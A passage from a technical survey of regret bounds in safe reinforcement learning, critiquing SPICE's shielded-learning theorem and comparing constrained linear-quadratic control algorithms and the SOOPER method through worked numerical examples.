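Only 1/T is certain to shrink with training. The table shows the bound with σ and every hidden constant set to 1. In the second column, ε = 0.01 and the last four terms add up to 0.05. In the third, they are all zero.

| Updates | Bound with these errors | Bound without them |
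|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.001 |

With a floor of 0.15, the bound on cumulative regret grows by 0.15 with every update, so it is linear in T.

Anderson and colleagues write in their abstract that SPICE "converges to the optimal safe policy under reasonable assumptions". The theorem supports this only if the projection error and all the biases vanish, and the paper does not prove that they do.

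The proof allows a better result when the errors shrink, because it uses a separate bias for each update and replaces these with the largest one only at the end. If the total bias at update t is 1/√t, the average over T updates is at most 2/√T, or 0.02 after 10,000 updates. Proving convergence this way would require a rate at which the model improves and the shield stops intervening.

### What the O notation hides

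The lemma of Janner and colleagues limits the error in the return to

2r_max [γ(ε_m + ε_π)/(1−γ)² + ε_π/(1−γ)]

SPICE's theorem shortens this to O(ε_m + ε_π). With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the factor in front of ε_m is 19,800. A model error of 0.001 then allows an error of up to 19.8 in a return that cannot exceed 100. The gradient also sums errors in Q over the whole discounted trajectory, which can introduce a third factor of the effective horizon.

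The theorem also uses the wrong measure for ε_m. It takes the lemma's definition of ε_m as a KL divergence, but the lemma's proof uses total variation distance throughout. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so if ε_m is a KL divergence, the term in the bound should be of order √ε_m.

A small example shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose a car either reaches the motorway, with probability 0.5, and then earns 1 at every step, or breaks down and earns nothing. The model's probability of reaching the motorway is 0.51. With γ = 0.9, the true return is 4.5 and the predicted return is 4.59, a difference of 0.09. The KL divergence is 0.0002, so the lemma gives a bound of only 0.036, which is smaller than the actual difference. Replacing the KL divergence with the total variation distance, which is 0.01, gives a valid bound of 1.8.

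The difference is larger with long horizons. At γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.0002 seems to guarantee an error of at most 4 out of 100. The corresponding total variation distance gives a limit of 198, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 100. The correction also means that this term shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. For a model with a fixed number of parameters that can match the true dynamics, KL divergence typically falls in proportion to 1/n after n observations, but total variation falls only like 1/√n. A hundred times as much data would therefore reduce the term tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The main theorem of Janner and colleagues already uses total variation, so it does not need this correction.

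SPICE's safety theorem uses yet another measure, the distance between the predicted and actual states, which can disagree with KL divergence in both directions:

- Suppose a car's next speed varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the model predicts this distribution exactly. Then ε_m = 0, but the actual speed is more than 0.1 m/s from the model's average prediction 92% of the time. A safety check that allows for errors of up to 0.1 m/s would have almost no guarantee.
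- Suppose instead that the car has no noise and the predicted speed is always off by 0.001 m/s. The same safety check would have a perfect guarantee, but the KL divergence would be infinite.

An engineer therefore can't measure one model error and use it in both theorems. In SPICE's experiments, the learned model is a piecewise linear function that predicts a single next state. Unless the software adds noise to this prediction, the model's KL divergence from the true dynamics is infinite wherever the prediction isn't exact, which makes the regret bound infinite too.

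### How model error acts twice

Model error increases the regret bound directly through ε_m and indirectly through the shield. A larger error requires a wider safety margin, so the shield intervenes more often.

Consider again a car with a speed of 0.9 and a limit of 1, where an acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed. Suppose it cannot brake, and its policy proposes accelerations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each prediction can be wrong by e, an H-step check allows accelerations up to 1 − 10He and changes all larger ones:

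| Error per step | Interventions with a 1-step check | Interventions with a 5-step check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 100% |

The shield would accept every proposal if the model were perfect, but with an error of 0.02 and a five-step check, it changes almost all of them. Anderson and colleagues observed a similar effect when error that built up over long safety horizons interfered with exploration and, on some tasks, slightly reduced the return.

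Interventions also increase ε_π. SPICE collects real data with the shielded policy but trains the network without the shield, so the two policies differ wherever the shield intervenes. If the shield changes half of the proposals in some state, the two policies have a total variation distance of 0.5 in that state. The lemma uses the largest distance over all states, so ε_π is at least ζ. With γ = 0.99, the lemma's limit reaches 100, the highest possible return, when ε_π is 0.005. The proved bound is therefore uninformative if the shield changes more than about one action in 200 in any single state. In Wang and Zhu's CartPole test, SPICE's shield intervened far more often than that.

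The projection error can grow as well, depending on what "best safe policy" means. If the comparison includes every policy that is safe under the true dynamics, ε must cover the gap between the shield's choice and the nearest safe action. In the table's example, an error limit of 0.01 and a five-step check reduce a proposal of 1 to 0.5. If the model's actual error is zero, the proposal is safe and the gap is 0.5. If the comparison includes only policies that the shield accepts, this gap disappears from the bound, but the car can have zero regret and still drive far too slowly.

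### Does an intervention have to cost reward?

A high intervention rate does not necessarily mean a poor return. Suppose the best safe acceleration is 0.9 and the network always proposes 1. The shield changes every action to 0.9, so ζ = 1, but the car drives optimally.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a theorem. The paper treats the shield as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens when it proposes each action, including any correction by the shield. The theorem assumes a perfect shield, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs then also converges with the shield, and an optimal policy for the shielded environment earns as much reward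 as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, the shielded agents had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unshielded agents.

The floor of L_R ζ therefore comes from a proof in which the learner gets no information from the steps that the shield changes, and shielding need not cause it. But the result of Oh and colleagues does not remove the floor for SPICE. It requires a perfect shield, which depends on exact knowledge of which actions are safe, and a learned model doesn't provide that. It also requires the shield to stay the same throughout training, while SPICE's changes with every new model. Finally, it concerns performance in the limit and gives no bound on how long a heavily shielded agent takes to learn.

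### Assumptions that deep networks violate

SPICE's proof assumes that the policies form a vector space, so that any two policies can be added and any policy can be multiplied by any number. But multiplying a car's accelerations by 1,000 gives commands that no car can follow. The proof also assumes a limit on the distance between policies, which contradicts the first assumption because multiplication can move a policy arbitrarily far away. Assuming a bounded convex set of policies instead would remove the contradiction, but neural networks of a fixed size do not form such a set, because representing the average of two networks' outputs generally requires a larger network.

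A more serious problem is that the mirror-descent bound requires concavity, which SPICE's list of assumptions omits. Verma and colleagues state this assumption explicitly (as convexity, because they minimise a cost). Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and steering left or right around it earns a reward of 10. The average of the two policies drives into the obstacle and earns 0, whereas concavity would require at least 10. The example also shows that the safe policies do not form a convex set.

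Verma and colleagues suggest using randomised policies to make the set convex. A car that chooses left or right by a coin toss at the start of each trip stays safe and earns 10. However, SPICE's shield corrects one action at a time and does not search for the nearest such mixture. Without concavity, analyses of gradient methods usually show only that learning approaches a policy that no small change can improve, which might be a long detour on the wrong side of the obstacle. Verma and colleagues point out that concavity also prevents the errors from building up over the updates.

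The return must also be Lipschitz in the policy, with constant L_R. This can fail when a small change in the policy can cause or prevent a crash. If braking 0.01 m/s² harder prevents a crash that would reduce the return by 100, L_R is at least 10,000 per m/s². An intervention rate of 1% then contributes at least 100 to the bound. Random variation in the dynamics can smooth out such jumps and make L_R finite, but L_R can still be very large.

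SPICE also differs from the algorithm in the proof. Mirror descent starts each gradient step from the projected, safe policy, whereas SPICE continues from the unshielded network, which can move further from the safe policies with every update. The proof also projects onto a fixed set, but in SPICE each new model changes which actions the shield accepts. If an early model wrongly excludes the best safe policy, the projection can move the agent away from that policy.

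### What the bound is good for

The theorem can't predict SPICE's regret on a real task because the constants are unknown and several assumptions fail. It can still help engineers identify sources of loss, and some experiments are consistent with it.

One prediction is that unnecessary interventions reduce performance. In REVEL's tests, Anderson and colleagues compared a shield that improved during training with one that stayed fixed. The improving shield performed better on four of ten tasks, and much better on two of those. In adaptive cruise control, where a car must follow another as closely as possible, the car with the fixed shield slowed down earliest, while REVEL's closed the gap faster without crashing. These results fit the theory, as does Wang and Zhu's comparison of VELM with SPICE, but the methods in both comparisons also differed in other ways, so neither isolates the effect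 of ζ.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield corrects an action. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, it is larger for a proposal of 5 than for a proposal of 1, even though the shield turns both into 0.9. Markgraf and colleagues report that in earlier studies, including experiments with real quadrotors, agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none. Such a penalty can reduce both ζ and ε_π, because it teaches the network to propose actions that the shield won't correct.

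Engineers can measure ζ by counting interventions, and they can estimate the model's error on new data. They usually cannot measure L_R or the other constants, so they cannot use the bound to work out whether halving the intervention rate would lower it more than halving the model error. A lower ζ is not always an improvement. Narrowing the safety margin also reduces interventions and improves the regret bound, but the car will start to break the speed limit if the margin no longer covers the real model error.

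## Linear systems: how fast regret can grow

SPICE's regret bound doesn't include a rate at which its model error shrinks. For linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action plus noise, researchers have proved how fast the model error shrinks and how much regret it causes in the meantime. Without safety constraints, the best possible regret over T steps grows like √T. An early algorithm for constrained systems achieved T^(2/3), and newer ones achieve √T, though definitions of safety and regret differ from paper to paper.

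### The linear quadratic regulator

Suppose a cruise control has to hold a car at a target speed. Let x be the car's deviation from that speed in m/s, and let u be the correction that the controller applies. A simple linear model is

next x = ax + bu + w

Here a is the share of the deviation that persists without a correction, b is how strongly the car responds to a correction, and w is a random gust of wind. Each step costs qx² + ru², where the first term penalises deviations and the second penalises large corrections. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of minimising the long-run average of this cost. In systems with several state and action variables, a and b become matrices. Since a cost is a negative reward, regret is the learner's total cost minus that of the comparison policy.

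If the controller knows a and b and has no constraints to obey, the best policy is u = −Kx for some fixed number K. With a = b = q = r = 1, the best K is 0.618, so each correction removes about 62% of the deviation. If the gusts have a variance of 1, the average cost is 1.618 per step. For any other K between 0 and 2 it is

J(K) = (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K))

Raising K by 0.1 increases the cost by 0.028, but raising it by only 0.01 increases the cost by just 0.0003.

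### Why certainty equivalence loses only the square of the error

Certainty equivalence means computing K as if the estimates of a and b were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if both estimates are within ε of the true values, and ε is small enough, the extra cost per step is at most Cε², where the constant C depends on the system.

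The proof first shows that a small error in a and b causes a roughly proportional error in K. It then uses an exact formula for the extra cost, which for one state and one action is

J(K) − J(K⋆) = Σ(r + b²P)(K − K⋆)²

K⋆ is the best K, Σ is the long-run variance of x under the controller in use, and Px² is the future cost that a deviation of x causes under the best controller. The formula contains no term proportional to K − K⋆ because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. If the cruise control overestimates b by 10%, it uses K = 0.591 and its cost is 0.14% above the minimum, compared with 0.0014% if it overestimates b by 1%.

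The condition that ε be small matters because a controller based on a bad estimate can make the system unstable. With K = 0.618, the cruise control multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.618b at each step. If the true b were above 3.24, each correction would overshoot by more than the deviation it was meant to correct, and the swings in the car's speed would keep growing.

No single threshold for ε works for all systems. Mania and colleagues give the example of a system with a = 1 and a very small b that is estimated as zero. The estimate is almost right, but in the resulting model, actions have no effect and no controller can hold the car at its target speed.

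The proved threshold can also be far stricter than necessary. For the cruise control, the general theorem has a constant of about 1.35 million and applies only if the parameter errors are below 0.0009, even though an error of 0.1 does almost no harm.

Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier robust controller designed by members of the same group. The robust controller allows for the worst error in the estimates. Its proved loss is proportional to ε, compared with ε² for certainty equivalence, but its guarantee holds for larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important while uncertainty is moderate, and that certainty equivalence does better once the estimates are good.

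### From estimation error to regret

Suppose a learner spends n steps exploring, which costs 1 extra per step, and then uses the resulting controller for about T more steps. After n exploratory steps, the parameter error is about 1/√n. This assumes that the real system is linear, since otherwise the error stops shrinking at some point. With every other constant set to 1, total regret is

- n + T/n if the loss is the square of the error
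- n + T/√n if the loss is proportional to the error

The first sum is smallest at n = √T, where regret is 2√T. The second is smallest at n = (T/2)^(2/3), where regret is about 1.9T^(2/3):

| Steps T | Exploration, squared loss | Regret, squared loss | Exploration, linear loss | Regret, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 292 | 877 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,300 | 18,900 |
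| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 136,000 | 407,000 |

With a linear loss, the learner has to explore for longer and still ends up with a worse controller.

A learner can also explore continuously by adding a little random noise to every action. Noise of size η adds about η² to the cost of each step and leaves a parameter error of about 1/(η√T) after T steps. If the loss grows with the square of the parameter error, total regret is Tη² + 1/η², which is again of order √T when η² = 1/√T. If the loss grows linearly with the error, total regret is Tη² + √T/η, and the best choice of η gives regret of order T^(2/3).

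In general, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T, even without constraints. Schiffer and Janson (2025) point out in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that this limit also applies to constrained problems, because a problem with very loose constraints is practically unconstrained. The open question was therefore whether the best rate for constrained systems was √T or worse.

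### Why a safety margin makes the loss linear

Suppose that no gust exceeds 1 m/s and that the car's deviation must never exceed 1.25 m/s. Under u = −Kx, the deviation is the latest gust plus a shrinking share of each earlier one. With K = 0.618, these shares are 0.38, 0.15, 0.06 and so on. If every gust is 1 m/s in the same direction, the deviation approaches 1/K, or 1.62 m/s. Keeping it within 1.25 m/s requires K to be at least 0.8, which raises the average cost by 5.6%.

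At K = 0.8 the cost curve is no longer flat. Lowering K would reduce the cost, and only the constraint prevents this. A safety margin raises K further, so the extra cost is roughly proportional to the margin.

If the engineer knows only that b is within ε of 1, the controller has to stay safe for b = 1 − ε, which requires K = 0.8/(1 − ε). The table compares the cost of this margin with the cost of overestimating b by ε in the unconstrained problem:

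| ε | Extra cost without a constraint | Extra cost of the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0014% | 0.46% |
| 0.001 | 0.000014% | 0.045% |

The margin adds this loss even when the estimate of b is exactly right. If the limit were 2 m/s instead of 1.25, the best unconstrained controller would already stay well within it. A small model error would then require no change in K, and the loss would again grow as the square of the error.

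### Exploring safely, then committing

*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) presents a controller that keeps a system within its limits while adding enough random noise to learn the dynamics. The noise has a fixed maximum size, and the controller treats it as an additional disturbance.

A computer cannot easily search for a safe K directly, because K enters the prediction through repeated multiplication. The average of two safe controllers may therefore be unsafe. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, which chooses how strongly each past disturbance affects the present state and action. In the cruise control example, these effects are the shares 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06. The worst possible deviation depends on the sum of their absolute values, so the search becomes a convex problem, which computers solve reliably. The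 method then adds a margin for model error.

After the exploration phase, the algorithm fits a new model and computes a final controller. Dean and colleagues prove that its relative extra cost after n exploratory steps is roughly

constant × (1 + M)/√n + M

M is the relative increase in cost from tightening the constraints to allow for the remaining model error. It falls to zero once the best controller also satisfies the tighter constraints. If the best controller reaches its limits exactly, M stays above zero as long as any model error remains.

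This is a bound on simple regret, since it concerns only the final controller. Later papers credit Dean and colleagues with a cumulative regret of T^(2/3). That rate follows from the explore-then-commit calculation if M also shrinks like 1/√n, but Dean and colleagues do not prove this and say M is hard to work out analytically.

They did compute M for a simulated system whose two states had to stay between −8 and 8 and whose one action had to stay between −4 and 4. The tighter constraints had no solution at model errors of 0.05 or more, but M was almost zero at errors of 0.03 or less. In this example, model error mattered mainly because it determined whether the cost guarantee applied at all. The algorithm could explore safely before the cost guarantee applied, since it could find a safe exploring controller when the initial error was 0.1.

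### Improving the controller along the way

The algorithm of Dean and colleagues improves its controller only after exploration ends. Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, update the controller repeatedly during one continuous run. They prove a cumulative regret bound of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They measure regret against the best linear controller u = −Kx that keeps the system within its limits for every possible disturbance.

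Each episode is twice as long as the one before. The algorithm explores at the start of an episode, fits a new model, and uses an improved controller without exploration noise for the rest. An episode of 8,000 steps has an exploration phase of about 8,000^(2/3), or 400 steps. To choose a controller, the algorithm minimises the cost as if the model were exact, but it requires the controller to be safe for every model that is still plausible, with a safety margin proportional to the model error bound.

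Unconstrained algorithms do not need a separate phase without noise. With constraints, exploration noise requires an extra safety margin, so noise of size η adds about η to the regret at each step instead of η². If the algorithm added noise throughout, its regret would be about Tη + √T/η, which is of order T^(3/4) at best. If it confines the noise to a short phase, it needs no margin for it during the rest of the episode, and the regret is of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 steps and constants of 1, this reduces the regret from 1,000 to 464.

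Switching between two controllers can also be unsafe, even if each is safe on its own, because after the switch the state still reflects the old controller's actions. The algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore changes the controller gradually, moving first to an intermediate controller that is safe under both the old and the new requirements, and then to the new one. This needs another small margin.

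If the numbers of states and actions both double, the regret constant becomes at least 16 times as large. Li and colleagues left open whether requiring safety forces regret to grow faster than √T.

### Truncated linear controllers

Schiffer and Janson answered this question for systems with one state and one action, using a stronger comparison policy. They limit the expected next state, ax + bu, rather than the actual one. When the noise has a known maximum, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. In the cruise control example, if gusts can reach 1 m/s and the limit on the actual deviation is 1.25 m/s, the expected deviation must stay below 0.25 m/s.

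The expected-state version also works for Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and will eventually push the actual state past any fixed limit. A truncated linear controller uses u = −Kx when this keeps the expected next state within its limits. Otherwise, it applies the input that brings the expected next state exactly to the limit.

A truncated linear controller can perform far better than the best safe linear controller. Suppose the gusts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and the expected deviation must stay below 4 m/s. An ordinary linear controller with K = 0.618 would almost never break this limit, but a large enough gust could cause it to. The only linear controller that is safe after every possible gust has K = 1, which always aims for a deviation of zero. Its cost is 2 per step, compared with about 1.62 for a truncated controller with K = 0.618. An algorithm could therefore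 have zero regret against the best safe linear controller and still have a total cost about 3,800 higher than the truncated controller's over 10,000 steps.

Linear controllers also do badly when the limits are asymmetric. If a car may be 5 m/s too slow but only 1 m/s too fast, u = −Kx still applies the same gain to errors in both directions.

### How a binding constraint helps the learner

Without constraints, using a good controller can reveal little about the system. Under u = −0.618x, the action is always the same multiple of the state, so the data show only the combined effect a − 0.618b. This equals 0.382 for the true values a = 1 and b = 1, but also for a = 1.2 and b ≈ 1.32. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two pairs, so unconstrained algorithms add noise or vary the controller.

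Truncation breaks this pattern. Suppose the deviation is 1.25 m/s and the controller must reduce the expected next deviation to 0.25 m/s, so it applies u = −1 instead of −0.77. The wrong model predicts an average next deviation of 0.18 m/s, but the true average is 0.25 m/s, and repeated observations reveal the difference. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" in their 2024 companion paper, the first of a two-part series.

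If the constraint affects a constant share of steps, the parameter error after t steps is about 1/√t without any added noise. The loss at each step is still proportional to the error, but exploration adds no further loss. Summing 1/√t over T steps gives about 2√T, or 200 for 10,000 steps, compared with 877 in the explore-then-commit calculation.

The 2024 paper proves √T regret when the noise is wide enough to carry the state from one limit past the other with constant probability, and T^(2/3) regret otherwise. These results apply to any class of comparison controllers that meets certain conditions, chiefly that a small change in the dynamics or the starting state changes the cost only slightly. The 2025 paper shows that truncated linear controllers meet these conditions and proves √T regret against them for any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are no more common than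 under some Gaussian distribution.

To cover every such case, the algorithm of Schiffer and Janson first explores for about √T steps and then checks how large the noise is compared with the limits. If the noise is large, the constraint takes effect often, which gives the learner free exploration. If the noise is small, the algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimated model and corrects the rare actions that might be unsafe. For example, suppose all constants are 1 and T is 10,000. The first 100 steps leave a parameter error of 0.1. The loss per step is the square of this error, or 0.01, which adds up to 100 over all the steps. Safety corrections happen on at most about 10% of steps, and each adds about 0.1 to the loss, for another 100 in total.

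Both papers are limited to one-dimensional systems. In a system with more dimensions, a single action often cannot bring the state back within its limits. For example, a car's brakes change its speed at once but its position only later. Schiffer and Janson note that with unbounded noise it is not even clear how to define safety for such systems.

### Many dimensions with chance constraints

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, reached √T regret for any number of states and actions by using probabilistic constraints. They assume Gaussian noise and require each limit to hold at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. Dean and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead use robust constraints, which must hold for every disturbance up to a known maximum.

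With a linear controller and Gaussian noise, the state has a Gaussian distribution in steady state, so the chance constraint becomes a limit on variance. If the car may be more than 2 m/s too fast on at most 5% of steps, the standard deviation of its speed can be at most 2/1.645, or 1.22 m/s. When gusts have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the unconstrained cruise control already meets this limit. Its speed has a standard deviation of 1.08 m/s and is more than 2 m/s too high about 3.2% of the time.

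The algorithm chooses a target covariance, which is a matrix of the variances of all states and actions and the relations between them. It works in two stages:

1. It finds the cheapest covariance that could be achievable under the dynamics that are still plausible. This choice is optimistic and may be unsafe.
2. It mixes this covariance with that of a policy known to be safe, using just enough of the safe one to satisfy the constraints with a margin for model error.

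It then moves gradually towards the new target. It also leaves the most recent observations out of its estimates, so that the state stays Gaussian given the data that determined the controller. Both precautions matter because it has to satisfy the constraint at every step, whereas an unconstrained algorithm only has to be right on average.

The margin depends on the model's uncertainty about the states and actions that the current controller produces, and using the controller generates data about those same states and actions. The learner therefore still has much to learn from a controller that needs a wide margin. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the resulting losses, measured against the best linear controller that meets the same chance constraints, add up to order √T. They leave open whether certainty equivalence could achieve the same rate with constraints.

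### Why the rates are hard to compare

| | Dimensions | Noise | What must stay within limits | Comparison policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Any | Bounded | Every state, with high probability for the whole run | Best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | One | Sub-Gaussian | Every expected state, with high probability for the whole run | Best truncated linear controller | √T |
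| Hutchinson and colleagues | Any | Gaussian | Each state and action, with probability 1 − δ at each step | Best linear controller with the same chance constraints | √T |

The last two rows have the same rate but different safety guarantees. With δ = 0.05, a controller can break a limit on about 500 of 10,000 steps and still satisfy the chance constraint. The comparison policy is allowed to do the same, so these violations don't count as regret.

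An engineer who wants at most a 5% chance of any violation in 10,000 steps could set δ to 0.05/10,000. But the regret constant of Hutchinson and colleagues contains a power of 1/δ, so it grows with T if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Even if the constant grew only like √(1/δ), the bound would become linear in T.

Adding a margin for the noise converts a limit on the expected state into one on the actual state. In Schiffer and Janson's setting, keeping the actual state within its limits over the whole run requires a margin that allows a failure probability of δ/(2T) on each side at each step. With Gaussian noise and a total failure probability of 5%, the margin is about 4.6 standard deviations for 10,000 steps and about 5.5 for a million. If the limits on the actual state are too close together to fit both margins, the conversion leaves no safe action.

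A better rate also doesn't guarantee lower regret over a realistic period. If one algorithm has regret 100√T and another has regret T^(2/3), the first has lower regret only after 10^12 steps, which is more than 3,000 years for a car that acts every tenth of a second.

### The controller that must exist beforehand

All of these algorithms need a safe prior policy, or enough initial knowledge to find one. Dean and colleagues need initial estimates accurate enough for their method to find a safe exploring controller. Li and colleagues assume that one known controller stabilises every system that is initially plausible, and that some linear controller satisfies the constraints with a margin. If the initial uncertainty is too large for their algorithm, they suggest exploring with a known safe policy until the uncertainty is small enough. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that taking no action is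 stable and safe, or that the engineer can supply a linear controller that is.

Schiffer and Janson assume a controller that can bring the expected next state back within the limits, with a little room to spare, even after a very large disturbance. For Gaussian noise and 10,000 steps, the controller must be able to do this from states about 8.2 standard deviations beyond either limit. They argue that, for long runs, this is only slightly more than any safe learner would need.

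The starting state matters too. Li and colleagues prove safety only for systems that start close to their target. Their theorem covers a drone hovering near a fixed point in the wind, but not its flight to that point.

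## Nonlinear systems: regret while the model improves

In a linear system, every observation helps to estimate the same few parameters, so a learner that drives a car gently also learns how the car would respond to hard driving. In a nonlinear system, gentle driving may reveal almost nothing about how the tyres grip in a fast corner. The learner has to collect data in conditions close to fast cornering before it knows whether they are safe.

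Several recent methods do this by being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. They run a policy only if it would be safe under every dynamics model consistent with the data. Among those policies, they favor ones that might earn high reward or would improve the model. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), also falls back on a safe prior policy whenever it cannot show that the learned policy is safe. It has a bound on cumulative regret.

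### When the prior policy takes over

After each episode, SOOPER fits a calibrated model and keeps only the dynamics that lie within the error bars of this model and all earlier ones, so the set of plausible dynamics never grows.

To check an action, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the trip would cost if the car took that action and then followed the prior policy to the end. The estimate has to hold for every plausible model. Searching for the worst one is intractable, so SOOPER simulates the trip with the model's average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

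Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(cₜ + λwₜ)]

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and wₜ is the model's uncertainty there. If the weight λ is large enough, Q is never below the true expected cost, whichever plausible model is correct. The learned policy may take the action only if

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

where d is the safety budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

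Suppose a car has a budget of 5 and pays 1 for every step in which it touches a tyre on the track. Leaving out discounting, the check might go like this:

| Place | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Learned |
| Gap between tyres, early in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Prior |
| Same gap, after more data | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Learned |

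The safety theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the expected cost of every episode is at most d. At the start of a trip, the prior policy alone is within this budget under every plausible model. Each successful check then shows that the car can take one more action and still hand over to the prior policy without exceeding the budget. Goodall's recovery-based shield also preserves a way back, but it keeps the system inside a set of safe states. SOOPER limits the expected cost instead, so the car may touch a tyre if the remaining budget allows it.

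The theorem needs a very large penalty. Its formula is

λ = C · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √D)β/σ

where C is the largest cost per step (or the kernel's largest value, if that is higher), D is the number of state components, β is the multiplier on the error bars and σ is the noise. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, D = 4, β = 17 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 50,000. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at a single step would then use up the whole budget of 5. In a simulated task, Wendl and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune. Higher values made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently, and lower values gave higher returns.

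### Training on trips that end early

The learned policy trains on simulated trips in the current model. A simulated trip ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest return the prior policy could earn from that state under any plausible model.

Suppose the prior policy would steer around the tyres and earn at least 40 from the gap onwards. The learned policy does better if it finds a slower approach to the gap that passes the check and earns 55. If there is no such approach, it can still earn the 40.

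This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard deep learning methods can solve. It also lets the learner see the consequences of an intervention, which SPICE's regret proof does not allow for. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent had no signal that it was triggering the prior policy, and costs stayed high in both tasks tested. With the early endings, the prior policy took over less and less often as training went on.

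SOOPER also adds a bonus to the reward, proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step. Part of the bonus helps find better policies among those already known to be safe, as in ordinary exploration, and the rest helps expand that set. Suppose the car must know its grip in tight turns before it can show that the gap is safe. It could learn this on open ground, but tight turns there earn no reward, so a learner that explores only where the reward might be high would never make them.

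In a test on CartpoleSwingup, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, average regret was lowest when the bonus was medium-sized. The agent did not expand the safe region enough when the bonus was small, and spent too many episodes exploring when it was large. The difference in regret shrank as the number of episodes grew.

### How the proof splits the regret

The regret theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

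R(N) = O(Γ^(7/2) √N)

where N is the number of episodes and Γ is the information gain, a measure of how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The proof splits the regret of each episode into two parts:

regret ≤ [J(π⋆) − J(π⋆ with fallback)] + [J̃(π̃) − J̃(πₙ)]

J̃ is the return in the planning problem with early endings, but under the true dynamics. π̃ is the best policy for that problem, and πₙ is the learned policy. Suppose the best safe policy π⋆ earns 60. If the prior policy took over on a fifth of π⋆'s trips and those trips earned 40, π⋆'s average would fall to 56, so the fallback part is 4. If J̃ is 56 for π̃ and 53 for πₙ, the planning part is 3, and the regret is at most 7.

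The planning part of the regret shrinks because the bonus makes the learned policy's predicted return at least as high as the best achievable return. The policy's actual return can therefore fall short of the best achievable return by at most the amount that the prediction was too high. The prediction can be far too high only if the trajectory passes through uncertain states, and the trajectory then also provides useful data about those states.

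The fallback part depends on how often the check would wrongly interrupt π⋆. The slack is the budget left over if the car follows π⋆ up to some step and then hands over. The check interrupts π⋆ only if the uncertainty penalties exceed the slack. By Markov's inequality, if the slack is 2 and the penalties average 0.2, this happens at most 10% of the time. As the model improves, the penalties fall and the interruptions stop.

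An interrupted policy never tries the action that the check rejected. To address this, the proof assumes that the prior policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, so that it occasionally tries almost any action. This introduces a factor into the regret bound, omitted in the O notation, that compares how likely the two policies are to take the same action. For steering and throttle between −1 and 1, this factor is at least 3 million if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and above 10^171 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

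The power of Γ comes from the multiplier β, which grows like √Γ:

1. The bound on the fallback part contains β³, because the proof picks up another factor of β each time it switches between simulated and real trips.
2. The last step of the proof squares this, which gives β⁶, or Γ³.
3. The squared uncertainties along all the trips add up to at most a multiple of Γ, apart from logarithms. N numbers whose squares add up to Γ have a sum of at most √(NΓ).

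Multiplying Γ³ by √(NΓ) gives Γ^(7/2)√N. The squaring looks avoidable, because one more switch between simulated and real trips should add only one factor of β, by the same lemma the proof uses earlier. That would give β⁴ instead of β⁶ and a bound of Γ^(5/2)√N.

### Which policies the theorem competes with

The fallback argument works only if the slack is positive at every step of every possible trip. Wendl and colleagues infer this from the assumption that the expected cost of π⋆ is strictly below the budget, but it does not follow, because the switching rule counts the cost the car has actually incurred, which can be far above average on an unlucky trip.

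The car that speeds for 100 steps on one trip in a hundred has an expected cost of 1, so it satisfies a budget of 2. SOOPER's rule would still stop it after about two steps of speeding, even with a perfect model. If the speeding earns extra reward, SOOPER never matches this policy's expected reward, and its regret grows in proportion to N. The theorem therefore bounds regret only against policies that stay below the budget by some margin on every trip. The rule is safer than a limit on average cost, because it prevents the rare but very large violations that such a limit permits.

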